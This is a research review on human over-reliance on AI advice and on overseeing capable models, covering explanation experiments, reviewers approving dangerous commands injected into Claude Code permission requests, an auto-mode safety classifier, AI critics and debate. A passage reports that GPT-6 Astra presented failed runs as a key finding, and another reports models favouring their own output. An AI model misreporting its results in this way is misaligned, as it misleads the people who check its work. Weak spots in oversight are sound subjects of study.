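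Although the display covers every option, all of its evidence comes from the same software. If the software has misread a smooth edge as irregular, the error strengthens the case for a 4 and weakens the case for a 2. The weights can also reveal the recommendation that the software is supposed to withhold. If all the options start out equally likely, the software would choose the one with the highest total weight, and users can find it by adding up the weights.

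### Two tests with different results

Le and colleagues tested their software on 302 online participants, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of them. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it referred to. The last group saw the evidence for all three prices and no recommendation.

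| | Recommendation with its evidence | Same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error in stated probabilities (Brier score) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Hiding the recommendation accounts for almost all of the fall in over-reliance. Adding the evidence for rival prices reduced under-reliance from 41% to 24%. People who saw evidence without knowing which price it supported often ignored it and judged the house for themselves. Those who saw all three sets of evidence could use it. They also gave the most accurate probabilities and took no longer than the other groups.

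Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with an ordinary recommendation, the full display lowered over-reliance by 20.6 points and raised under-reliance by 6.6. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, the full display would lower their average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, even if they corrected every wrong answer they rejected. An organisation using an AI that accurate would therefore give up some average accuracy to catch more of the AI's errors.

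The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors the AI caused. In the two groups without a recommendation, "over-reliance" means only that people gave the same wrong answer as the AI, which they might have done without any evidence from it.

In a follow-up study, 95 people explained their choices in writing. One house had a high price, but the evidence strongly opposed "high" and uniformly supported "medium". All the participants who saw this evidence chose "medium". When the evidence for two prices was evenly balanced, some participants noticed that the AI was uncertain. The display can therefore help people notice a doubtful answer, but it is less likely to help when the AI is confident and wrong.

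*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. 375 participants in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The evaluative AI group could click one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against. Their average Brier score was 0.230, the worst of the five groups, compared with 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.200 for people with no AI. The differences between groups were not significant.

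One reason may be that participants had to ask for the evidence, whereas Le and colleagues displayed it from the start. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened all of it. The model's score of 0.178 was also only slightly better than that of unaided people, so using it well could not have helped them much.

The task also had only two possible answers, so evidence against an above-median income was evidence for a below-median one. The case for the rival answer was therefore the same list of features with the signs reversed. A one-way explanation that included the unfavourable features would have contained the same information. Kornowicz also measured the accuracy of people's estimates rather than over-reliance, so the experiment does not directly contradict the main result of Le and colleagues.

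### Similar cases and opposed explanations

Past cases with known outcomes are another kind of evidence for rival answers. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) tested the use of such cases with 16 orthopaedic doctors, ten specialists and six trainees. Each doctor checked 18 X-rays for spinal fractures, which gave 288 decisions in all. After a doctor's first answer on each X-ray, the software showed the two most similar past X-rays whose diagnosis matched that answer and the most similar one whose diagnosis did not.

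Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which was not a significant change. The doctors changed 16 answers, correcting 11 of their 61 wrong first answers (18%) and giving up only five of their 227 right ones (2%). This is encouraging, but 16 changes are very few, and no comparison group took a second look without the similar cases.

Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the trainees did, although the trainees rated the similar cases as more useful. The trainees had less room to improve, because their unaided accuracy was 83%, compared with 76% for the specialists. Similar cases can also mislead. One X-ray was of a fracture that is hard to see on plain film, and its closest matches had no fracture. A doctor who had overlooked the fracture could have taken those images as confirmation that there wasn't one.

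*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested a "judicial" protocol, in which the doctor judges between two opposed explanations. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 X-rays chosen for their difficulty. They answered alone and then saw two heatmaps, one for each diagnosis. Experienced readers became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced readers benefited less, possibly because comparing the two explanations was too demanding. The result for experienced readers is close to the significance threshold and comes from a subgroup of the 16 participants, so it justifies a larger trial but not adopting the protocol.

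Neither study compared its method with an ordinary recommendation. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe an experiment that makes this comparison, although they were still collecting data. In one version, a single system presents two diagnoses and a justification for each. In another, two systems each argue for a different diagnosis, which resembles debate between AI systems. All participants use the ordinary recommendation for the first five cases and one of these two versions for the next five, so an improvement could come from practice.

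### Comparing the AI's label with other images

A simpler method helps doctors check the AI's answer without arguing for any rival. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a display that put the AI's label for a chest X-ray beside four other X-rays that physicians had given the same label. If the AI's label is "collapsed lung", the doctor can check whether the patient's X-ray looks like four confirmed collapsed lungs. The 69 physicians in the study, including 25 radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each kind of support. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

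| Support | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Label alone | 64% | 27% |
| Label and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Label and four matching images | 69% | 27% |

The paper says its method had the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI got right. Across all the X-rays, average accuracy, calculated from the table, was about 55% with matching images and 52% with the label alone. When the AI was wrong, the images did not measurably protect users from its mistakes.

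Wrong labels did not lower accuracy either, but this is weak evidence that the physicians resisted them. Physicians without AI correctly diagnosed only 24% of the X-rays that the AI got wrong, so accuracy had little room to fall. The accuracy figures also don't show whether physicians who were wrong had accepted the AI's label or made a different mistake.

The matching images may help less in catching the AI's errors because they illustrate only its answer. An X-ray can resemble four examples of one disease but look even more like four examples of another. Adding images of the most plausible rival would let the reader compare the two, as the similar cases did for the orthopaedic doctors.

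### A ranked list and a single line of reasoning

The largest of these medical trials is evidence against simply listing rival answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a description and one or two scans, which gave 2,020 assessments. One group had no support, and the other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

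| Format | Radiologists | Change in accuracy from no support | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 24 | +5.0 points | 75% | 69–75% |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | +2.5 points | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 20–37% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | +12.2 points | 80% | 70% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. The last column gives ranges because the researchers separated wrong diagnoses with a sound explanation from those with a flawed one. For the list, the column shows how often radiologists did not follow the first item when it was wrong.

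Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the list, but not with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists overrode wrong answers about as often when they saw only the diagnosis as when they also saw the reasoning. The advantage over the bare diagnosis seems to have arisen because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists accepted over 90% of its right answers.

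Differences in GPT-4's accuracy also complicate the comparison with the list. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases, while the first item on its list was right in 13. That gap of 15 percentage points is larger than the 9.7-point gap between the two groups of radiologists. When the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists were still more accurate with step-by-step reasoning. But this advantage disappeared in the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the format could have mattered most.

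The override rates have the same weakness. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the rates come from different cases, and the radiologists may have found the mistakes in the list format harder to recognise. A radiologist might also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without GPT-4's help. Even so, the gap between overriding at most 37% of wrong diagnoses and around 70% is too large to ignore.

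In three of the seven cases where the first item on the list was wrong, the second was right. The radiologists could have got many of those cases right by weighing the items on their merits, but most stayed with the first.

### Letting people read the sources

In all of these designs, the software or the researchers select and arrange the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) instead let people read the AI's source documents. The study asked 208 online participants to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI got wrong. For each claim, participants saw the verdict, the AI's certainty and two documents they could open on the same screen, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

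Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents protected people from misleading explanations, because many participants described checking the explanations against the documents. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much they helped. Participants could also choose to do more research, which may have kept acceptance low by letting them reject a verdict without working out the right answer.

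Across the three groups, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only about 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, so putting the documents on the same screen probably helped. But explanations reduced reading. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% with the two kinds of explanation.

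The documents have an advantage over weights of evidence because their contents do not depend on the AI's interpretation. A reader can discover that a document contradicts the verdict, while a user of the house-price display could not tell from the weights that the model was mistaken. But someone still has to judge the documents. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to consider them reasonably reliable. Some participants treated statistics as a sign of credibility, which would be a poor test for an overseer to use.

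### Why the results differ

Ranking the rival answers makes a list much less like evaluative AI. The radiologists' list put one diagnosis first and, in the example Spitzer and colleagues print, gave a reason why each of the other four was less likely. This made it closer to the contrastive explanation Bluster might give for the first diagnosis. Le and colleagues showed the evidence for each price without ranking the prices, and their participants accepted fewer errors than people who saw a recommendation. The radiologists' result counts against ranked lists but is only weak evidence against unranked ones.

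The ranking cannot be the whole problem, though, because radiologists who saw a single diagnosis were much more willing to override it. A list may discourage people from thinking of other answers. Spitzer and colleagues cite research by Fischhoff on fault trees (diagrams of the possible causes of a failure), which suggests that the more possibilities people see, the more complete the set appears. In their printed example, a woman has a mass in one eye and tumours elsewhere in her body. The right answer, melanoma of the eye, was not among the five diagnoses listed, so even a radiologist who compared all five carefully and chose the best one would have been wrong.

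This makes it hard to choose the number of options. If there are only two, the evidence for one may just be the evidence against the other, while five give people more to compare and may lead them to assume that nothing is missing. The best result for unranked evidence came from a task with three options, but no experiment has varied the number while keeping everything else the same.

The list and the step-by-step reasoning were similar in length, averaging 209 and 189 words, so reading load does not explain why the list did worse. Reading load may matter more when people have to seek out the evidence, since over a third of participants in the evaluative AI group of the income experiment left some of it unopened. It may also explain why less experienced readers gained less from opposed heatmaps, which they had to interpret before they could compare them.

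Expertise seems to help when users can directly assess the evidence, such as an image of a fracture. But the ranked list gave no significant benefit, even to radiologists working on cases in their own specialty. Expertise also would not help much with weights of evidence, unless the expert could check the features behind them.

Software could reduce the risk of an incomplete list by including a "none of these" entry that shows which features of the case the listed answers explain poorly. In the eye example, none of the comments on the list mentioned that the patient had been blind in the affected eye for several years. The software would not have needed to have the right answer to point this out, and pointing it out would have given the radiologist a reason to look beyond the list.

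## When checking costs less than it saves

In Warren and colleagues' study, putting the AI's sources on the same screen probably encouraged participants to read them. Differences in how much effort checking takes are the best available account of why the same kind of explanation helps in one study and fails in another. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes a wrong answer much easier to spot than it would be if people did the task unaided, and when they have enough to gain from checking. This account works less well when the explanation also persuades people that the AI is right.

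### A choice between accepting and checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. A person can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort, but the answer is sometimes wrong. People weigh these options, often without being aware of it.

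The researchers describe this cost-benefit model in words. As an inequality, a person checks if:

Effort of checking < increase in the chance of being right × reward for being right

Checking must also take less effort than doing the task alone, or the explanation adds nothing.

Their experiments used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was real. The AI suggested an exit, and its explanation was the path it had taken. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a right answer earns 50 cents, and anyone who checks carefully always finds the right exit. Checking then raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points, which is worth 10 cents.

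This example uses invented numbers and prices effort in cents. Solving a small maze costs 2 cents and solving a large one costs 15. Following a highlighted path through the large maze costs 4 cents, but one time in five the path goes through a wall and the person still has to solve the maze. That adds 3 cents on average, for a total of 7. Tracing written directions ("left, up, right") through the large maze costs 14 cents, or 17 with the same 3 cents added, so it would be easier to ignore them and solve the maze.

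| Maze | Support | Lowest cost of being sure | Value of being sure | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Suggestion alone | 2 | 10 | Solve it |
| Small | Highlighted path | 2 | 10 | Solve it |
| Large | Suggestion alone | 15 | 10 | Accept |
| Large | Written directions | 15 | 10 | Accept |
| Large | Highlighted path | 7 | 10 | Check |

The explanation changes what people do only in the last row. Even in that row, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI is right more than about 89% of the time, so an explanation can stop working because the AI has improved. The inequality includes only the overseer's own reward. A missed cancer harms the patient far more than the radiologist, so a check that is well worth making for the patient may not seem worth the radiologist's effort.

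### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model with 731 online participants, using mazes that were 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. The AI was right on about 80% of the mazes. Whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the large mazes but made no measurable difference in the small and medium ones. The estimated reduction in the large mazes was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), apparently in log-odds. If so, a person who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions would accept about 15% of them with a highlighted path (plausibly 6% to 29%). The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes, but the result there was too imprecise to confirm or rule out.

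Written directions did no better than the suggestion alone. This is the clearest support for the model, because the directions and the other explanation gave the same information about the path and differed mainly in how hard they were to use.

Larger rewards also helped. In an experiment with 114 people, each participant solved some large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent and others for 50 cents. The larger bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 60%. Highlighting paths, which made the suggestions easier to check, cut those odds by about 90%.

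Another 76 people could earn 100 credits per maze with the AI's suggestion alone, or fewer if they also wanted an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People evidently value explanations that save effort, as the model predicts. But 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, and people may want to save effort without intending to check anything.

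The most striking result came from 15 people whose highlighted path turned blue after going through a wall. Each saw only three wrong suggestions, but it is still impressive that they rejected all 45. However, the software could turn the path blue only because it had already detected the illegal move. It could therefore have withheld the suggestion, and nobody would have needed to oversee it.

### Why mazes are a favourable case

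A path through a maze is hard to find but easy to check. If it reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the exit must be right. Few explanations come this close to proof. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

Vasconcelos similarly concludes in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few ways to produce explanations that take much less work to verify than doing the task by hand. According to the paper, its explanations were deliberately perfect, unlike real ones.

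The researchers had first tried a different task, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both studies early because they saw no large effect, and did not report the figures. They think even five paragraphs were too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text.

That is plausible, but it shows a weakness in the cost-benefit model. Whenever an explanation fails, someone can say afterwards that it did not save enough effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier explanations of law school admission questions failed because they were too complicated. Cohen and colleagues later found that written explanations helped people with questions from such a test. The model fits both results if the later explanations were easier to check, but it cannot show that they were.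 A better test would measure how long people take to solve the task and to check the explanation, then use those times to predict over-reliance in a new group.

### Saving time without catching more errors

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) report results that are harder to reconcile with the model. They tested several explanations in a game called Coloured Trails (296 participants) and a simulated radiology task (424 participants). The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. But they helped people finish sooner and often made them more accurate, without changing how demanding the task felt. People seem to have used the explanations to decide faster rather than to check more.

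The inequality is consistent with this if an explanation also changes how reliable the AI seems. Suppose the highlighted path in the maze example makes someone believe the AI is right 90% of the time instead of 80%. Checking now seems worth only 5 cents and costs 5.5, so the person accepts the suggestion, even though the explanation has made checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting their experiments, for instance by not revealing the AI's accuracy and giving no feedback during the main task.

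In line with this interpretation, the review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that Vered's participants showed more automation bias when they received explanations of individual recommendations after a good first impression of the AI. The same explanations improved their focus, so paying closer attention did not protect them.

Effort alone does not prevent over-reliance either. In the loan experiment, users of the GPT-4 chat spent the most time and kept the fewest of their initially correct answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but over-reliance persisted. Some of those who trusted chatbots most checked the chatbot's answers by asking it again.

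The relevant effort is therefore that of a check that could reveal the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes sources, which make an answer easier to verify, from explanations, which may only make it feel complete. The cost-benefit model explains weak automation bias well, but it explains the strong form less well, in which people see the contrary evidence and follow the AI anyway.

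### What the wider reviews measured

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest synthesis of this research, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured how well people and AI perform together, not how much people over-rely on AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to either comparison, and the researchers suggest that the field should focus less on explanations.

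That advice goes too far for oversight, because an explanation can leave combined performance unchanged while making people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The average also combines experiments with very different results.

Relative skill did matter. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. When identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the inequality, skill reduces the effort of a check and makes it more likely to succeed.

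In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments and found that the effect of explanations may depend on feedback. When people had explanations and learned the right answer after each case, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. When they had explanations but no feedback, the combination tended to fall short by 0.31. Feedback could teach people what the AI's explanations look like when it is wrong, so they know which answers are worth checking.

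This evidence is only correlational, because none of the 10 papers that included feedback, out of 74, varied it experimentally. The credible interval for the gain runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Many overseers would also have to wait for feedback. A radiologist, for example, may not learn about a missed cancer for months, if at all.

Romeo and Conti's review of 35 experiments on automation bias, with 19,774 participants, is closer to the overseer's problem. The experiments most commonly measured agreement with wrong AI recommendations. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations alone are often not enough, and that getting people to verify the AI's output is more promising. They did not pool the results, so the review cannot show how much more verification achieves.

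In a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who reviewed the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Warning people that the AI could be wrong made them check more, while stressing their responsibility did not. But thorough people may make better decisions for other reasons, so persuading others to check more might improve their decisions less than the correlation suggests.

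The highlighted paths worked by making verification quick, so verification and explanation are not really alternatives. According to the review, there is also a tension between Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that easier explanations help, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that more demanding interfaces help. Under the inequality, the two findings appear compatible. Making people wait or answer first makes accepting the AI's answer take more effort, while an easy explanation makes checking it take less. Either change makes checking more attractive by comparison.

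### Long experiments with small stakes

One objection to this research is that the experiments themselves produce over-reliance. They often give people 20 to 50 similar cases in a row, with little to gain from getting them right, so participants may get bored. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested the effect of session length. They asked 47 people to identify the professions of 50 others from short biographies, with help from an AI that was wrong one time in five. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, and the rest did them in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Within each schedule, some saw explanations and others did not.

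In most groups, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five biographies, and people spent progressively less time on each biography. Both boredom and growing trust in the AI would produce this pattern. The experiment used short sessions to try to separate the two, but average over-reliance per person did not differ significantly between the schedules, and when analysed by block it was higher with short sessions. Participants found ten sessions annoying, so splitting up the work may not have made it less tedious. The experiment was too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

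Boredom probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Among people who worked in one sitting, estimated over-reliance was already above 45% in the first block, although some of them would have made the same mistakes without the AI. Long runs of similar cases are also normal in some real jobs, such as breast screening.

Zhang and colleagues did not vary the stakes. In the maze experiment with bonuses, people accepted fewer errors when they had more to gain, which partly supports the objection. But Romeo and Conti did not find a significant effect of risk on automation bias in the studies they reviewed, and high-stakes work often leaves less time for checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite clinicians who had no time to examine explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

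Over-reliance is probably also greater at work than in these experiments, because researchers often make the AI wrong in 20% to 50% of cases to get enough errors to study, while a deployed system may be wrong far less often. If the AI in the maze example were wrong once in 100 mazes, checking the highlighted path would cost about 4 cents and be worth half a cent. A right answer would have to earn more than $4, instead of 50 cents, for checking every path to be worthwhile.

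## Overseeing a model whose work the overseer could not do

The radiologists, pilots and loan judges in these experiments could all have attempted the task without the AI, but people who oversee frontier models often could not do the model's work themselves. A manager may have to grade a model's 40-page report on a subject they never studied, and an engineer may have to approve a command they could not have written. How far the findings apply to these overseers depends on five conditions that most of the clinical experiments met.

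| Clinical experiment | Grading a long report | Reviewing code | Approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained reader with their own answer | At best, a rough idea of what the report should say | An idea of what the code should do | A goal, but often no view on each command |
| A few possible answers | Countless possible reports | Many programs that would work | Approve or reject |
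| A known truth | Expert opinion, if anyone has the expertise | Tests, for the cases they cover | The consequences, once they appear |
| One case at a time | Many claims that depend on each other | Changes that affect other parts of the program | Dozens or hundreds of commands |
| Advice | Advice | Code that will run later | A command that runs at once |

If overseers have no answer of their own, the software cannot explain why its answer is better than theirs. They also cannot compare its output with their own judgement, so they will catch an error only if they notice it while reading. Researchers also cannot calculate these overseers' RSR or RAIR, because both measures require an answer given before seeing the software's.

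Software can set out the evidence for each of three house prices, but not for every report a model might have written. A report can also be partly wrong, and then the overseer has to decide which parts to keep.

Nobody can calculate an over-reliance rate without knowing which outputs are wrong. Code is the easiest of the three to check because an engineer can run it, but tests reveal only the errors that someone thought to test for.

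Long outputs give the overseer more chances to miss something. If an overseer judges each sentence correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they have a 12% chance of judging every sentence correctly in a 20-sentence report. Each sentence may also look reasonable even though the report rests on a bad assumption.

Finally, a suggested mammogram grade has no effect until a doctor acts on it, but an agent's command takes effect as soon as the user approves it. If the command deletes the only copy of a file, a second reviewer cannot restore the file.

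### Whether experts can still judge the work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it.

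*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round of hand-grading in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The graders gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference in quality that automatic tests had missed, since the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

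These results show that specialists can still find faults in a frontier model's work when they do the same work themselves, but not how many faults they missed. One error from the October round shows how much the grading depends on expertise. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who has run such experiments would suspect the limit, but another reader might believe the false finding.

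Such faults may become harder to find. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. A reader who checks only whether each fact is true would not notice that a report answers the wrong question.

People already miss serious faults when they have little time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants had 30 minutes to analyse data with an AI agent. The researchers designed the task to provoke label leakage, an error in which the agent defines an outcome using the same data it then uses to predict it. For example, a company may want to predict which customers will leave but have no record of who left before. The agent could define a leaver as anyone who rarely logs in, then "predict" leavers from how often they log in. The model seems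 to be over 90% accurate, but the figure is meaningless.

Of the 20 analyses that participants submitted, 15 included a trained model, and 11 of those contained this error. This shows that people can pass on a result that is wrong as a whole even though every step ran without a problem. The figure does not measure how often the error happens at work, because the researchers chose a task that would produce it.

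People may still recognise good work that they would not have done themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI surpassed them only in checking the code. Another thought an AI review was the best of all and noted its thorough search for inconsistencies in the code. These scientists could check a reported inconsistency much faster than they could have found it themselves.

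### What people approve when an agent asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer, and for a long time it asked permission before most of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default for many users. A separate AI classifier now reviews each action in this mode and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

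Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the figure does not measure over-reliance. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

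They blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers' over-reliance rate of 86% was higher than even the least experienced radiologists' rate in the mammogram experiment. The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught six of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

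Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, though the people who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. Another weakness of the study is that Anthropic used it to justify a change to its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and developers may read more carefully when a command could destroy their own work.

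Many developers, however, choose not to review commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An overseer who has switched off the requests can make only omission errors, because there are no requests to accept.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its individual requests. They may find a plan easier to compare with what they had in mind. But people can also reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the gap does not prove that they catch more errors in plans. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. The study gives little reason to expect such review to work unless reviewers have far fewer requests to read.

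### Giving non-experts an assistant

Some researchers have tried to give overseers something to compare a model's output with, even when the overseers could not have produced that output themselves. One approach gives non-experts an AI assistant and scores their judgements against those of experts. The experts' judgements serve as the correct answers, which an overseer of a more capable model would not have. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, trace this approach to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, known as sandwiching, and to question-answering experiments by Bowman and colleagues in 2022.

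Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied a similar test to fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and treated careful human ratings as the correct answers. Online workers judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

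The researchers then tested ten forms of assistance for the workers. The best showed search results and quotations but no verdict. It helped workers when the AI was right, did no harm when the AI was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Displays that added the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led workers to over-rely on the AI. The house-price experiment had a similar result.

However, as the workers improved with practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and the more leading displays made them less accurate. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing its display on its own staff.

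The arrangement also leaves many errors unchecked. The AI's verdict stood on the other 1,638 sentences, and its accuracy figures imply that about 125 of those verdicts were wrong, which is more than half of all its errors.

### Critiques from another model

A second model can also criticise the first one's work. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained models to write critiques of AI-generated code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these models caught more bugs than unaided people. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless.

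But the critics also invented bugs. A person working with a critic invented fewer than the critic alone, though Jain and colleagues note that such teams did not outperform the AI overall. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models checking whether code meets its requirements also criticised correct code, and that more detailed instructions could make them do so more often.

False objections matter more as the overseen model improves. Suppose ten of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic objects to eight of those ten and to a fifth of the 90 correct programs. Then 18 of its 26 objections are false. If only two programs contain a bug and the critic objects at the same rates, more than nine in ten of its objections are false, and an overseer has good reason to start ignoring them. These numbers are invented, but the share of false objections rises in this way for any critic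 that objects to correct programs at a steady rate.

An objection is more useful if the overseer can test it quickly. An engineer can check the claim "this function fails on an empty file" in a minute, but has to search for a problem if told only that "this function is unreliable". Elasky and colleagues studied five pairings of a stronger AI model with a weaker one, which judged whether the stronger model's solutions to programming or logic problems were correct. They found that critiques helped only when they were checked. Because the judges were AI models, the results apply to people only by analogy.

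In three pairings, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. The critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and judges checked the solutions much less often once they had a critic's opinion; they took the critic's word instead. In Epoch's November tests, models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to have a model review itself.

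### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which has argued better. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to oversee systems more capable than the judge, who does not need to solve the problem. They assumed that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

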